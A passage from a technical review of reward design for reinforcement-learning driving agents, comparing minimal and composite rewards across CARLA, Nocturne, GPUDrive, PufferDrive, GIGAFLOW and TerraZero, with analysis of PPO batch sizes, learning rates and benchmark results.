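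Beukman and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which PPO collects so much data for each small policy change that learning is stable but too slow to finish within a fixed number of samples. The failed driving run may be an example, since it had only about 2,400 rounds of policy updates, compared with 9,800 in the successful run. However, they studied only tasks with frequent rewards and excluded those that need a lot of exploration. Learning to leave a standstill may be closer to the tasks they excluded.

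They advise keeping the mini-batch size and learning rate fixed when using more simulators, and making more updates per round. In the driving test, this would mean splitting the 4,096 samples into 16 mini-batches of 256, which would bring the total back to 156,000 updates. If the Roach reward then worked, a policy could train with it on data from many parallel simulators without large mini-batches. This approach has a limit, though. Roach's published settings make 960 updates per round, and the policy broke down with the higher Atari learning rate. Splitting CaRL's 65,536 samples into mini-batches of 256 would mean 768 updates per round, so the learning rate would probably have to be lower.

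Raising the learning rate also works only within limits. In the language-model experiments by Li and colleagues, the square-root rule kept PPO's learning curves nearly the same for batches from 256 to 2,048 answers, but not at 4,096. Hilton and colleagues tested their adjustments successfully on 16 video games, but they shrank the batch from its usual size, so their results are weak evidence about very large batches. They also changed how PPO limits each policy change, because adjusting the learning rate alone does not make PPO behave the same at every batch size.

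### Which explanation has the most support?

The best-supported explanation is that the failed run made too little progress because it had fewer updates and its learning rate was not raised to compensate. Studies of language models and robot hands have found that larger batches at a fixed learning rate slow learning or worsen the result. The explanation also fits the fact that the policy was only starting to accelerate when training ended.

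The next explanation is the early conflict between the terms of Roach's reward. It explains the particular way the policy failed and why CaRL succeeded with equally few updates, but the evidence is indirect. The two explanations fit together, since a shortage of updates would do the most harm under a reward that slows early learning.

CaRL's reward plausibly has noisier gradients, and this is the only one of the four explanations that addresses why CaRL's score went up. But nobody has measured the noise, and this explanation doesn't account for why the Roach policy stood still.

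Jaeger and colleagues' own hypothesis, that the policy lacked the noise to escape standing still, has the least support. It could still be right for this reward, because standing still is a more stable trap than most of those in the other studies' tasks. The hypothesis would be more convincing if the policy still failed with four times as many updates.

This ranking matters for the larger claim about simple rewards. If slow progress caused the collapse, the Roach reward may also scale, given a higher learning rate, more updates or a moving start, and CaRL's reward would have the advantage of working without them. The test with a halved learning rate would be a good first step. At 22 hours per run, five runs for each reward would take about nine days on one GPU.

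## What rewards do agents in Nocturne and GPUDrive learn from, and how far have they scaled?

The CARLA planners each learned as a single car among scripted traffic. Research that began in 2022 with the simulator Nocturne trains many cars together in a scene, and the share of goals its agents reach has risen from 72% to more than 99%. Over the same period, the usual reward shrank to three terms. The shorter reward may not have caused the improvement, because the goals, the simulators and the amount of training changed too.

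### Nocturne: a goal bonus with shaping

Nocturne (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) is a two-dimensional simulator that builds its scenes from Waymo recordings. Each vehicle's goal is to match the final position, speed and heading of the human driver it replaces. A vehicle reaches its goal when it is within 1 metre of the position, 1 m/s of the speed and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of the heading. It then receives 80 points and leaves the scene. A vehicle that hits another vehicle or a road edge also leaves the scene, with no further penalty. The recording controls every vehicle for the first second, and the policy then has eight seconds, or 80 steps, to reach the goal.

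To help the policy find the bonus, Vinitsky and colleagues added three shaping terms:

$$r_t = 0.2\left(1 - \frac{\|x_t - x_g\|}{\|x_0 - x_g\|}\right) + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{|v_t - v_g|}{40}\right) + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{f(h_t, h_g)}{2\pi}\right)$$

Here $x$, $v$ and $h$ are position, speed and heading, and the subscript $g$ marks the goal's values. The function $f$ gives the angle between two headings. Each term reaches 0.2 when the vehicle matches the goal, so a vehicle can receive up to 0.6 per step.

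These terms reward closeness at every step, like the lane bonus that made it worthwhile to park just short of the destination. Nocturne's goal bonus is only just large enough to prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car beside its goal loses 0.8 points by delaying the bonus for one step and gains at most 0.6 from the closeness terms. If the bonus were below 60 points, waiting could earn more than reaching the goal. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the shaping affects which policy is best, and they let users of the benchmark choose their own reward.

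They trained one network, shared by up to 20 vehicles per scene, with an asynchronous version of PPO. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Training for 3 billion steps took about two days on one GPU. In 200 unseen scenes, 71.7% of vehicles reached their goals and 20.3% hit another vehicle or a road edge.

Most of the difficulty came from interacting with other vehicles. About a quarter of the vehicles had a recorded path that crossed another vehicle's. As the number of crossings rose, the goal rate fell steeply and the collision rate climbed. The policy had learned to drive to a goal but was poor at waiting and merging.

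### GPUDrive: the goal alone

GPUDrive runs many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor. Kazemkhani and colleagues used it to train a policy on ten scenes to a 95% success rate in less than three minutes. Training in Nocturne took about ten hours with settings matched as closely as possible.

GPUDrive's default reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with none of Nocturne's shaping terms. The goal is also easier to reach, because an agent only has to come within a set distance of it, at any speed and heading. There is no collision penalty, so a crash lowers an agent's return only if it ends the drive or hinders the agent from reaching the goal. The simulator has an option to end the drive after a crash.

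Kazemkhani and colleagues released agents that reach 95% of their goals on 1,000 training scenes. They describe the agents as extremely aggressive about reaching their goals and suggest using them to test how other planners handle unusual traffic.

The reward was minimal partly because some terms, such as a reward for staying in the middle of the lane, were hard to define. GPUDrive stores roads as sets of lines and doesn't record which lines make up a lane.

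### Three terms on 10,000 scenes

Cornelisse and colleagues used GPUDrive to find out how reliable such agents become with more scenes and more training. The reward for each agent is

$$r = 1.0 \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{goal}] - 0.75 \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] - 0.75 \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{off road}]$$

where each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent has to come within 2 metres of its goal, and the simulator then removes it. A collision doesn't end the drive, so an agent can collect several penalties. If it has one collision and still arrives, it ends up with 0.25 points before discounting, slightly more than it would get for standing still. With two collisions it ends up with −0.5.

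Training used PPO on 800 scenes at a time, with up to 64 agents in each, and switched to a new set every 2 million steps. The network was small, with about 50,000 parameters and no memory of earlier steps. In the main experiment, it learned from 10,000 scenes for one to two billion agent steps, which took a day on one GPU.

The mini-batches held 16,384 samples, as many as in the final CaRL run and 16 times as many as in the run where Roach's reward failed. At these settings, a billion steps gives about 122,000 updates, three times as many as in the failed run. So agents can learn well from a sum of three terms with large mini-batches, at least when training also includes plenty of updates.

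| Agents | Reached goal | Collided | Went off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in training scenes | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| All, in unseen scenes | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| Only those that start more than 2 metres from their goal | 99.40% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The last row is the fairest measure of driving because the other rows include many parked cars, which only have to stay still. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies on 100, 1,000 and 100,000 scenes. With 10,000 or more training scenes, they found no significant difference in performance between those scenes and unseen ones.

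Small error rates add up when a scene contains many agents. In 896 of the 10,000 unseen scenes, at least one agent crashed, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Roundabouts accounted for 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Large vehicles had trouble with tight corners and parking lots. Some agents with distant goals ran short of time and tried to squeeze past other vehicles.

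Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their agents crash about once every 30 minutes, or once every 25 kilometres at 50 km/h. They cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco, so the agents crash roughly a thousand times as often per kilometre.

The agents also struggled with situations that were rare in the training data. Fewer than 2% of the recorded drivers reverse or make a U-turn. When Cornelisse and colleagues moved the goals behind the agents in 13 scenes where every agent had succeeded, the success rate fell to 53.5%. After 15 minutes of further training on those scenes, it returned to 100%. This shows that the policy can learn the manoeuvre quickly, but not that it can turn round in scenes it hasn't practised on.

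### Can designers choose the collision rate?

Developers of self-driving cars sometimes need simulated traffic that causes dangerous situations. Cornelisse and colleagues say their agents can be tuned to a specific collision rate for this purpose, but report no experiment testing this.

The obvious method is to change the collision weight. Suppose an agent will miss its goal unless it squeezes past a queue, with a 50% chance of hitting a car. At a weight of 0.75, the expected collision penalty is 0.375 points and the agent can gain up to 1 point, so it should try. At a weight of 3, the expected penalty rises to 1.5 points, so the agent should wait.

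The weight controls how much risk is worth taking, but the collision rate also depends on the traffic and the agent's skill. A designer would therefore have to train agents at several weights and measure how often each one crashes. Lowering the weight should cause more collisions, but raising it may not prevent many, because some of the remaining collisions are probably mistakes the agent already had good reason to avoid.

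In a later experiment, Distelzweig and colleagues used reward conditioning to train one policy, then ran it with aggressive, normal and cautious settings. The aggressive version collided most often, as intended, but the cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one. They attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic provoking unsafe interactions.

### Why three terms are enough here

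A reward for reaching the goal is useful only if an untrained policy sometimes reaches it. In these scenes it does, because the goal is close and a human driver reached it within nine seconds. Cornelisse and colleagues say that accidental success is inevitable on such small maps if the policy explores enough.

Parallel simulation collects enough experience for agents to learn from rare successes. Each round of PPO collected 524,288 agent steps, enough for about 5,800 full-length drives. If only one random drive in a thousand reached its goal, a round would still contain about six successes. By comparison, a round of the final CaRL run could fit about 33 one-kilometre drives at 18 km/h.

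The policy's input also helps, because it includes the goal's position relative to the agent. The critic can therefore learn that being closer to the goal means a higher expected return, and PPO can then favour actions that bring the agent closer, long before it arrives. In effect, the critic learns from experience what Nocturne's designers wrote into the position term.

The recordings also replace some of the missing reward terms. A recorded end point is usually in a sensible lane, which gives the agent a reason to end up in one. The time limit discourages slow driving, as a speed term would. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that with unlimited time, a vehicle could easily solve any Nocturne scene by creeping forward.

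Even so, a three-term reward can teach agents to stand still. An untrained agent is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so at first it receives mostly penalties. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that the critic's value estimates may then become too low, leading PPO to make acceleration less likely until the agents freeze. They recommend preventing this with a large enough entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions random.

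Another remedy is to drop the penalties and remove agents when they collide. Early drives then mostly earn zero instead of a negative reward, so nothing discourages the agent from moving before its first success. The risk that agents learn to stand still is therefore not limited to long composite rewards.

### What short scenes leave untested

These results do not show that a goal reward would work on a route that takes minutes, where an agent would almost never reach the goal by chance and discounting would leave little of the reward. A designer could split the route into nearby goals, but choosing them is part of the driving problem, and agents in Nocturne and GPUDrive skip that part because their goals come from recordings of human driving.

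Traffic rules are also largely untested. Cornelisse and colleagues left out traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists. Their agents can see stop signs and lane lines, but the reward doesn't depend on obeying them. An agent can cut through an empty oncoming lane without penalty, as long as it doesn't touch a road edge. The reward also doesn't encourage human driving habits, which other projects teach by penalising departures from recorded human behaviour.

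### PufferDrive: the same task in minutes

*PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a rebuilt version of GPUDrive that trains at about 300,000 steps per second on one GPU. The paper reports that agents needed about 48 hours of training to reach 80% of their goals in Nocturne, 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and four minutes in PufferDrive.

PufferDrive also reproduces the results on 10,000 Waymo scenes in about 15 minutes instead of 24 hours. At 300,000 steps per second, that allows about 270 million steps, compared with one to two billion in the original experiment, so training must need fewer steps as well as run faster.

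The new simulator can also give agents one goal after another on large CARLA maps, so that they drive indefinitely, but the release post reports no success rates for this. At the end of 2025, traffic lights and rewards for obeying traffic laws were still planned features.

Later projects have used PufferDrive with both kinds of reward. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) trained agents for 2 billion steps on 80,000 Waymo scenes using only goal, collision and off-road terms, and made the ride smoother by restricting the available actions. *Pictura* (2026) turned PufferDrive into a simulator more like GIGAFLOW, with pedestrians and cyclists that also learn.

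### A return to many terms

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, from June 2026, also builds on PufferDrive but uses a GIGAFLOW-style composite reward. An agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, speeding, reversing and harsh driving. Smaller terms cover lane position, forward progress and time. Training uses reward conditioning with twelve coefficients per agent, one of which sets how close the agent must get to its goal.

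The reward has many terms, but almost none of them give points to a stationary car. At the highest weights, a car parked perfectly in its lane earns less than 0.02 points over a 20-second episode. The reward has no equivalent of Roach's full reward for waiting at a red light, which may help explain why agents can train well on it despite its many terms. A car could still avoid penalties by not moving, though.

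The policy trained on this reward for 25 billion steps in 335,000 nuPlan scenes, with mini-batches of 32,768. It serves only as a privileged teacher, which a second network learns to imitate from rendered images. This student drives all the vehicles while it trains, and the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each situation.

In the paper's main scaling result, the student's driving kept improving up to 150 million steps, whereas a student trained only on the teacher's driving levelled off at around 100 million. In a separate test with a smaller network, imitation in self-play needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same score. These results support using self-play to train camera-based policies, but they don't show how the reward affects scaling, because the student learns from demonstrations.

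### Three terms with more difficult traffic

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) returns to the three-term reward and changes how the traffic behaves instead. In each episode, half the agents get only the task reward. The other half, called probing agents, also get a reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain of what to do.

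To measure uncertainty, the researchers run the network five times with different parts randomly switched off and compare the outputs. The probing reward is the change in a neighbour's uncertainty since the previous step. As with CaRL's route completion, these changes add up to the net change, so a probing agent gains nothing by staying near a neighbour whose uncertainty is already high. Probing begins only after 750 million steps of ordinary training, and in tests every agent drives normally.

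After 1.5 billion steps in PufferDrive, 99.41% of agents in unseen Waymo scenes reached their goals without a collision, compared with 99.29% after ordinary self-play. The gain was larger on data from other sources, where only one car used the policy and the rest replayed recordings. The success rate rose from 97.97% to 99.12% on nuPlan and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2, another set of recorded traffic. (The nuPlan figures are success rates and not closed-loop scores, so they aren't comparable with CaRL's.)

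The Waymo result is less clear than it looks, because the overall collision rate also rose, from 1.92% to 2.25%. Marvi and colleagues say the extra collisions happened in drives that failed anyway. But only 0.28% of agents missed their goals, and only 0.29% both collided and reached them. Together these groups are too small to account for a 2.25% collision rate, so that rate must be calculated on some other basis. The results on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 are better evidence that harder traffic helps.

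Marvi and colleagues also tested reward conditioning with the same three terms, and success on Waymo fell from 99.29% to 94.70%. Fixed weights did better than variable ones over the same number of steps, which is useful evidence if "simple" means having fixed weights. Because both versions had three terms, the result is only weak evidence on whether adding terms is harmful. The gap might shrink in a much longer run, since a conditioned policy has to learn many driving styles.

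### Does any of this work compare the two kinds of reward?

None of the papers in this line of work, from Nocturne to the two 2026 papers, compares a minimal reward with a composite one under the same conditions.

| Study | Reward | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Goal and three shaping terms | 3 billion steps | 71.7% of goals reached |
| Kazemkhani and colleagues | Goal only | 1,000 scenes | 95% of goals reached, in training scenes |
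| Cornelisse and colleagues | Goal and two penalties | 1–2 billion steps | 99.8% of goals reached |
| *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* | Composite, with random weights | 25 billion steps for the teacher | Student improves up to 150 million steps |
| Marvi and colleagues | Goal and two penalties, plus a probing reward for half the agents | 1.5 billion steps | 99.4% reach the goal without a collision |

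The first three rows don't isolate the effect of dropping the shaping terms, because Nocturne's agents also had to match a final speed and heading, could see only a 120-degree cone, and left the scene after a collision. Any of these differences could have lowered their goal rate. Nocturne's shaping might even have helped under those conditions, but Vinitsky and colleagues report no results without it.

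The success of the three-term reward shows that shaping is unnecessary for short drives to a nearby goal. A composite reward can also work at the same scale, as it did for the 25-billion-step teacher. The closest to a direct test of the two is still the imperfect comparison by Distelzweig and colleagues.

A proper test would take little compute with PufferDrive. Researchers could train one policy on the three terms and another on the same terms, with the same weights, plus Roach-style bonuses for speed and lane position. They would need to test each reward with a small and a large mini-batch, as in the CARLA experiment. With five runs per combination and a billion steps per run, the 20 runs would take about 19 hours on one GPU at 300,000 steps per second.

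## How did GIGAFLOW train at the largest scale with a summed reward?

GIGAFLOW's agents learned to drive even though it adds up ten reward terms and trains with mini-batches a thousand times as large as the ones that suited Roach. They may have succeeded because standing still earns almost nothing under this sum, while reaching a single goal earns several times as much. This explanation is based mostly on calculations from the sizes of the terms, since no published experiment removes individual terms.

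### The scale of the run

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulate 38,400 worlds at once on one machine with eight GPUs. Each world holds between 1 and 150 agents on a stretched, skewed or mirrored version of one of eight CARLA maps. The agents range from pedestrians to large vehicles and differ in size and handling, but a single network of about three million parameters controls them all. Every 0.3 seconds, each agent picks one of 12 actions. Each action pairs one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration.

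An agent starts at a random place and gets a final goal on the map, with up to three waypoints to visit first. It sees points along the nearby lanes, each labelled with the driving distance from there to the next goal, but it isn't given a planned lane to follow. As in GPUDrive, these distances let the critic learn the value of getting closer, although the reward has no term for progress.

A full run covers a trillion transitions (one agent's experience of one step), or 1.6 billion km of driving, and takes just under ten days. Each PPO update uses 256,000 samples. Training discards about 80% of the transitions before the updates and goes through the rest three times, which implies about 2.3 million updates, 60 times as many as in the run where Roach's reward failed. The learning rate starts at 0.0005, only twice the rate in that run, whereas the square-root rule would call for about 30 times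 the rate. Because GIGAFLOW had so many updates, its success doesn't show what happens when updates are scarce, and neither do the GPUDrive results.

### Ten terms in a "minimalistic" reward

The table lists the reward terms and the ranges from which each agent randomly draws its weights. In each row, $w$ is that term's weight.

| Term | What the agent receives | Weight or range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 for reaching a waypoint or the final goal; at the final goal it must also be slower than 3 m/s | No weight, but the required distance varies from 2 to 12 m |
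| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | −w for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −w per step for each limit it exceeds: 3 m/s² forwards or backwards, 3 m/s² sideways, and a jerk of 5 m/s³ | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane alignment | Up to 0.0025w per second for facing along the lane; up to −w per second for facing the wrong way, and more for driving the wrong way | 0.00025 to 0.025; a second weight, from 0 to 1, sets how much speed matters |
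| Lane centring | −w per second for each metre from its preferred position, plus a small bonus near that position | 0.00025 to 0.0075; the preferred position is up to 0.5 m either side of the centre |
| Velocity | Up to w per second for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed at 0.0025 |
| Reversing | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Stop line | −w for crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
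| Time step | −w per second, except when stationary | Fixed at 0.000025 |

The reward has thirteen numerical settings, ten of them random, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it a "minimalistic reward function" and say they do not design delicate reward terms. The velocity term is a shaping term, since its stated purposes are to speed up early learning and help agents avoid gridlock.

The description fits better when GIGAFLOW is compared with Roach, because GIGAFLOW's reward contains no target speed. An agent has to learn from collisions to brake for a pedestrian, and it gets no reward for stopping behind a queue.

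### What standing still earns

For a car that roughly faces along its lane, the reward for lane centring in one step is

$$r_{\text{centre}} = -w\,\Delta t\left(|x - b| - \frac{0.05}{e^{|x-b| - 0.5}}\right)$$

where $x$ is its position across the lane in metres, $b$ is its preferred position and $\Delta t$ is 0.3 seconds. A car parked exactly at $b$ gets the largest possible bonus, $0.082\,w\,\Delta t$. An episode lasts 1,200 steps, or 360 seconds, so at the highest weight the bonus adds up to 0.0075 × 360 × 0.082, or 0.22 points. Facing along the lane adds at most another 0.02, for a total of about 0.25 points.

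Most parked cars would earn less than that. The centring term is positive only within about 8 centimetres of the preferred position, and a car parked a metre from that position can lose 2.6 points over the episode.

A moving car earns the same lane bonuses as a parked one, plus up to 0.9 points per episode for velocity and 1 point for each goal. Moving is still worth more with a discount factor of 0.999, since parking perfectly forever has a return of at most 0.20, while one goal reached after 200 seconds is worth 0.51.

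The reward terms also give agents little reason to drive around without arriving. If an agent is right beside its final goal and would earn nothing after reaching it, it loses 0.001 points by delaying one step. The velocity and lane bonuses for that step add up to at most 0.00095, so arriving is slightly better.

Some penalties are much larger. The comfort penalty can reach 0.3 points per step, and at its average weight a single violation cancels 20 seconds of the velocity reward. At the highest weights, driving the wrong way at 10 m/s cancels the reward for reaching a goal in less than four seconds. An agent can avoid these penalties by not moving, so the summed reward gives it a reason to stand still. Unlike with Roach's reward, however, a stationary car collects almost nothing.

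### A slow start

The distances driven suggest that the agents hardly moved at first. After 10 billion transitions they had driven 3 million km, an average of 3.6 km/h. The average was about 12 km/h between 10 billion and 100 billion transitions, and about 20 km/h in the rest of the run. These averages are estimates from rounded totals, and they include pedestrians and time spent in traffic jams or waiting at lights.

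Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy at several stages of training in a scene where all lanes but one are blocked. After 100 million transitions, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided collisions, but only those nearest the open lane got through. After 10 billion, agents in the farthest lane sometimes got through, and after 100 billion, all agents did.

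So the policy could already drive during its slow phase but could not handle dense traffic. Its low average speed may therefore reflect gridlock as much as a tendency to avoid moving. Either way, training with a summed reward seems to have taken a long time to produce good driving. The final CaRL run used 300 million samples in total, no more than 3% of the number in GIGAFLOW's slow phase, although the two kinds of sample are not directly comparable.

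### Random weights as a possible way out

With reward conditioning, each agent's input includes its own reward weights but not those of other agents. An agent with a stop-line weight near zero learns to run red lights when this helps it reach a goal, and the agents around it learn to expect this from some drivers. A few agents have lane-alignment weights so low that they will drive against traffic.

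Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested whether the weights change the driving by running the policy in nuPlan scenes with 200 random combinations of settings and measuring which setting best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most, followed by the required distance to the goal. An agent with a small required distance changes lanes to get closer to its goal, while one with a high lane-centring weight stays in its lane even when a change would be faster. The collision weight was not among the six most influential settings, perhaps because a trained policy rarely has to choose between crashing and making progress.

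Random weights could also help training get started, although nobody has tested this. About 1% of agents, or 26,000 of the roughly 2.6 million acting at once, draw both a collision weight and an off-road weight below 0.3. If one of them hits something at 2 m/s, it loses at most 0.5 points, or half the reward for reaching a goal, whereas an agent with the maximum collision weight loses 3.2 points. Agents with low weights therefore have more reason to keep moving while they still drive badly. All agents share one network, so what these agents learn about steering could help those with higher weights. This would resemble Knox and colleagues' proposal to raise the crash penalty gradually, except that small and large penalties would exist at the same time.

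The available evidence suggests that this mechanism isn't necessary. In one ablation, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues switched off the randomisation of the reward, and the policy still learned to drive. Distelzweig and colleagues fixed the weights of their composite reward, using the same values for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and the lane terms as GIGAFLOW uses for its safest driving, with both main penalties at 3. Their policy must have moved, because it sometimes caused collisions with rule-based traffic, and under their rules a stationary car is never at fault. But they don't report how often it reached its goal, and its nine-second scenes are easier to start in than a large map.

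Random weights may even slow learning down, as they seem to have done in Marvi and colleagues' three-term experiment.

### Discarding what the critic already knows

Most driving is uneventful. When a car drives straight along an empty road, the critic predicts its return almost perfectly, so the sample contributes very little to PPO's updates. GIGAFLOW removes such samples with advantage filtering. The advantage estimates how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic predicted.

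After each round of driving, the algorithm estimates the advantage of every transition and finds the largest absolute value. It updates a running average of these maximums and sets a threshold at 1% of that average. PPO then trains only on transitions whose absolute advantage is at least the threshold. If the running average is 2, the threshold is 0.02, so the algorithm discards an action that turned out 0.01 points better than expected and keeps one that led to a crash and turned out 1.5 points worse than expected. Since the threshold moves with the average, nobody has to adjust it when the scale of the rewards changes.

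The filter removes about 80% of all transitions, and over 90% early in training. This raises throughput from 0.53 to 1.2 million transitions per second, because computing updates takes longer than simulating traffic.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained a policy without the filter. It learned more slowly, as they expected, but it also levelled off at a clearly lower score on the LAV set of CARLA routes. In self-play, up to 5% of its episodes ran out of time before the agents reached their goals.

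The filter may also help agents that have stopped moving. A car that has been parked for a while is easy to predict, so most of its samples would fall below the threshold, and its rare attempts to drive would make up more of each mini-batch. The ablation doesn't show whether this helps agents start driving, since the policy trained without the filter also learned to drive.

### No test of the individual terms

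The other ablations cover noise in the vehicles' movement, random vehicle handling, the randomisation of the reward weights and the policy's access to those weights. Each used about a third of the full run's compute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give a bar chart of each version's total shortfall from a perfect score across nuPlan, Waymax and the LAV routes. The chart's axis ends at 25 points, and a parked car would lose about 100 points on Waymax alone, so none of these versions got stuck standing still. The full run falls short by about 8 points on the same three benchmarks.

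None of the ablations removes a reward term or changes the mini-batch size, so they don't show whether GIGAFLOW needs all ten terms or whether a goal reward with two penalties would have worked as well.

### Red lights and other design outside the reward

Part of GIGAFLOW's design is in the simulator. Red lights, for instance, never last longer than ten seconds during training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose this limit because discounting makes agents impatient. While a car waits for $n$ steps, the value of everything it expects to earn afterwards shrinks, so waiting costs it

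$$(1 - \gamma^n)\,V$$

where $V$ is its expected return once it drives on. Suppose $V$ is 3, roughly three nearby goals. Waiting for ten seconds then costs 0.10 points, a full minute costs 0.54 and two minutes cost 0.99. An agent with a stop-line weight of 0.5 should wait at a ten-second light but run a one-minute light. With short lights, only agents with very low stop-line weights have a reason to drive through on red.

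The trained policy also waits at the much longer red lights in the benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive. The network has no memory, so it presumably can't distinguish a wait of more than ten seconds from a shorter one. A policy with memory might learn that longer red lights are unusual and behave differently.

Training also took work that the short description of the reward leaves out. The designers switched lights off in a fifth of episodes. Up to 5% of agents were temporarily blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The designers excluded these erratic agents from training, so the network learned to cope with bad drivers without learning to imitate them. Before the final run, they used an automatic search to tune PPO and the simulator. They also watched videos of collisions to find errors in the code.

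### Benchmark results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on all three benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier planner in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA longest6 | 92 | 83 |
| CARLA LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are the most impressive, because the policy had never trained on a real road map or a recording of human driving. In CARLA, the traffic and staged hazards were new to it, but it had trained on versions of the same maps. The Waymax score multiplies the distance driven, as a percentage of the human drivers' distance (capped at 100%), by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road. The comparison assumes full progress for the other planners, so their scores are upper limits and GIGAFLOW's lead may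 be larger than reported.

Most of the policy's remaining collisions were hard to avoid. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to sensor noise or to scenes that started in an impossible state. They count only five of its 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes as both avoidable and the policy's fault. This is their own classification, but they published videos of every case.

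GIGAFLOW trained an excellent policy with a ten-term summed reward, but its results can't establish how much of that success is due to the sum, because GIGAFLOW also differs from earlier planners in its traffic, simulator and amount of training. Sisask and colleagues followed the same general approach but did not reach this performance.

### What does 3 million kilometres between incidents mean?

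In a separate test, GIGAFLOW agents drove over 3 million km on average between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. An incident means colliding or leaving the road, so running a red light doesn't count.

The conditions were favourable. Each world held 50 agents instead of up to 150, all using the same policy with its weights set for safety. Movement was free of noise, the traffic lights followed CARLA's normal timing, and the agents treated vehicles as slightly larger than they were. They made 15 decisions per second, compared with about three during training. Their average speed, calculated from the distance and the time, was about 20 km/h.

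Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. But those drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry, whereas the GIGAFLOW agents met only careful copies of themselves.

Self-play policies tend to look safest when the other cars use the same policy. The policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained with a three-term reward caused a collision in 0.5% of difficult scenes under that condition, and in 4.0% when the other cars followed IDM. GIGAFLOW's varied agents should reduce this problem, but its results still differ greatly between settings. The Waymax scenes add up to 98 hours of driving, so the five avoidable collisions alone amount to one every 20 hours. Those scenes are short and often busy, which makes this rate hard to compare with the 3 million km figure. That figure is best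 read as evidence that GIGAFLOW can simulate stable traffic for a very long time, not as an estimate of safety on real roads.

### The cost of samples and the choice of weights

Jaeger and colleagues object to GIGAFLOW as an alternative to CaRL because GIGAFLOW needs about 1,000 times as many samples and someone still has to tune its reward weights at test time.

The first objection matters for simulators such as CARLA, which are too slow to collect a trillion samples. But GIGAFLOW simulates a million km for under $5, so the full run costs less than $8,000 in rented computing. The run takes just under ten days on eight GPUs, while CaRL's 300 million samples took a week on the same number. GIGAFLOW therefore collects over 2,000 times as many samples per hour. The $8,000 doesn't include the work of building such a simulator, and Apple has not released its own.

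The second objection is harder to answer, because the trained policy can't drive until someone has chosen its weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to match an ideal recorded driver, as an additional step after training. Distelzweig and colleagues similarly argue that, with ranges, the effort of shaping the reward becomes a search for a good distribution of weights.

Tuning after training at least takes much less compute, because each trial requires only a test drive, not a new training run. The same network can also supply aggressive, cautious and careless traffic for other experiments. CaRL learns a single driving style, and changing it would require retraining.

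### The same kind of reward in TerraZero

*TerraZero*, a July 2026 paper from the company Applied Intuition, provides the strongest evidence that GIGAFLOW's approach works elsewhere. Its reward follows GIGAFLOW's, with a goal bonus and terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane alignment, lane centring, velocity and reversing. The simulator also penalises traffic-light and stop-sign violations. Like GIGAFLOW, TerraZero uses reward conditioning in training.

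The main changes are in the scenes. The maps come from real cities, and the learning agents share the road with rule-based cars, jaywalkers, construction sites and groups of crashed vehicles, so the policy can't rely on everyone driving as it does. The agents also receive less route information than GIGAFLOW's agents, only the relative position of one goal. The simulator hides even that in 30% of cases so that the policy learns to follow the road sensibly without it.

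Training also uses a softer version of advantage filtering. It picks short stretches of driving at random, favouring those with large advantages, instead of discarding samples below a threshold. It then reweights each stretch in the update to correct for the uneven selection.

*TerraZero*'s policy scored 94.2 on Val14 in reactive traffic, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8 and just below DriveRL's 94.3. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder nuPlan scenes with accidents, construction zones and blocked lanes, it scored 70.9. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed and the three-term policy of Distelzweig and colleagues both scored 42. The gap between the two learned policies can't be clearly attributed to *TerraZero*'s longer reward, because the three-term policy also trained without rule-based traffic or traffic lights. *TerraZero* attributes its interPlan result to training on similar situations.

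The objection about tuning also applies to *TerraZero*, which uses one trained network for both benchmarks but sets the reward weights and vehicle handling separately for each. On a larger set of 335 interPlan scenes, the policy avoids causing a collision in 95.5% of them, but its route-progress score is only 67.1 out of 100. So with a GIGAFLOW-style summed reward, the policy learned to stay safe in unusual situations more reliably than it learned to get through them.

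## What does a minimal reward leave untaught, and how is the gap filled?

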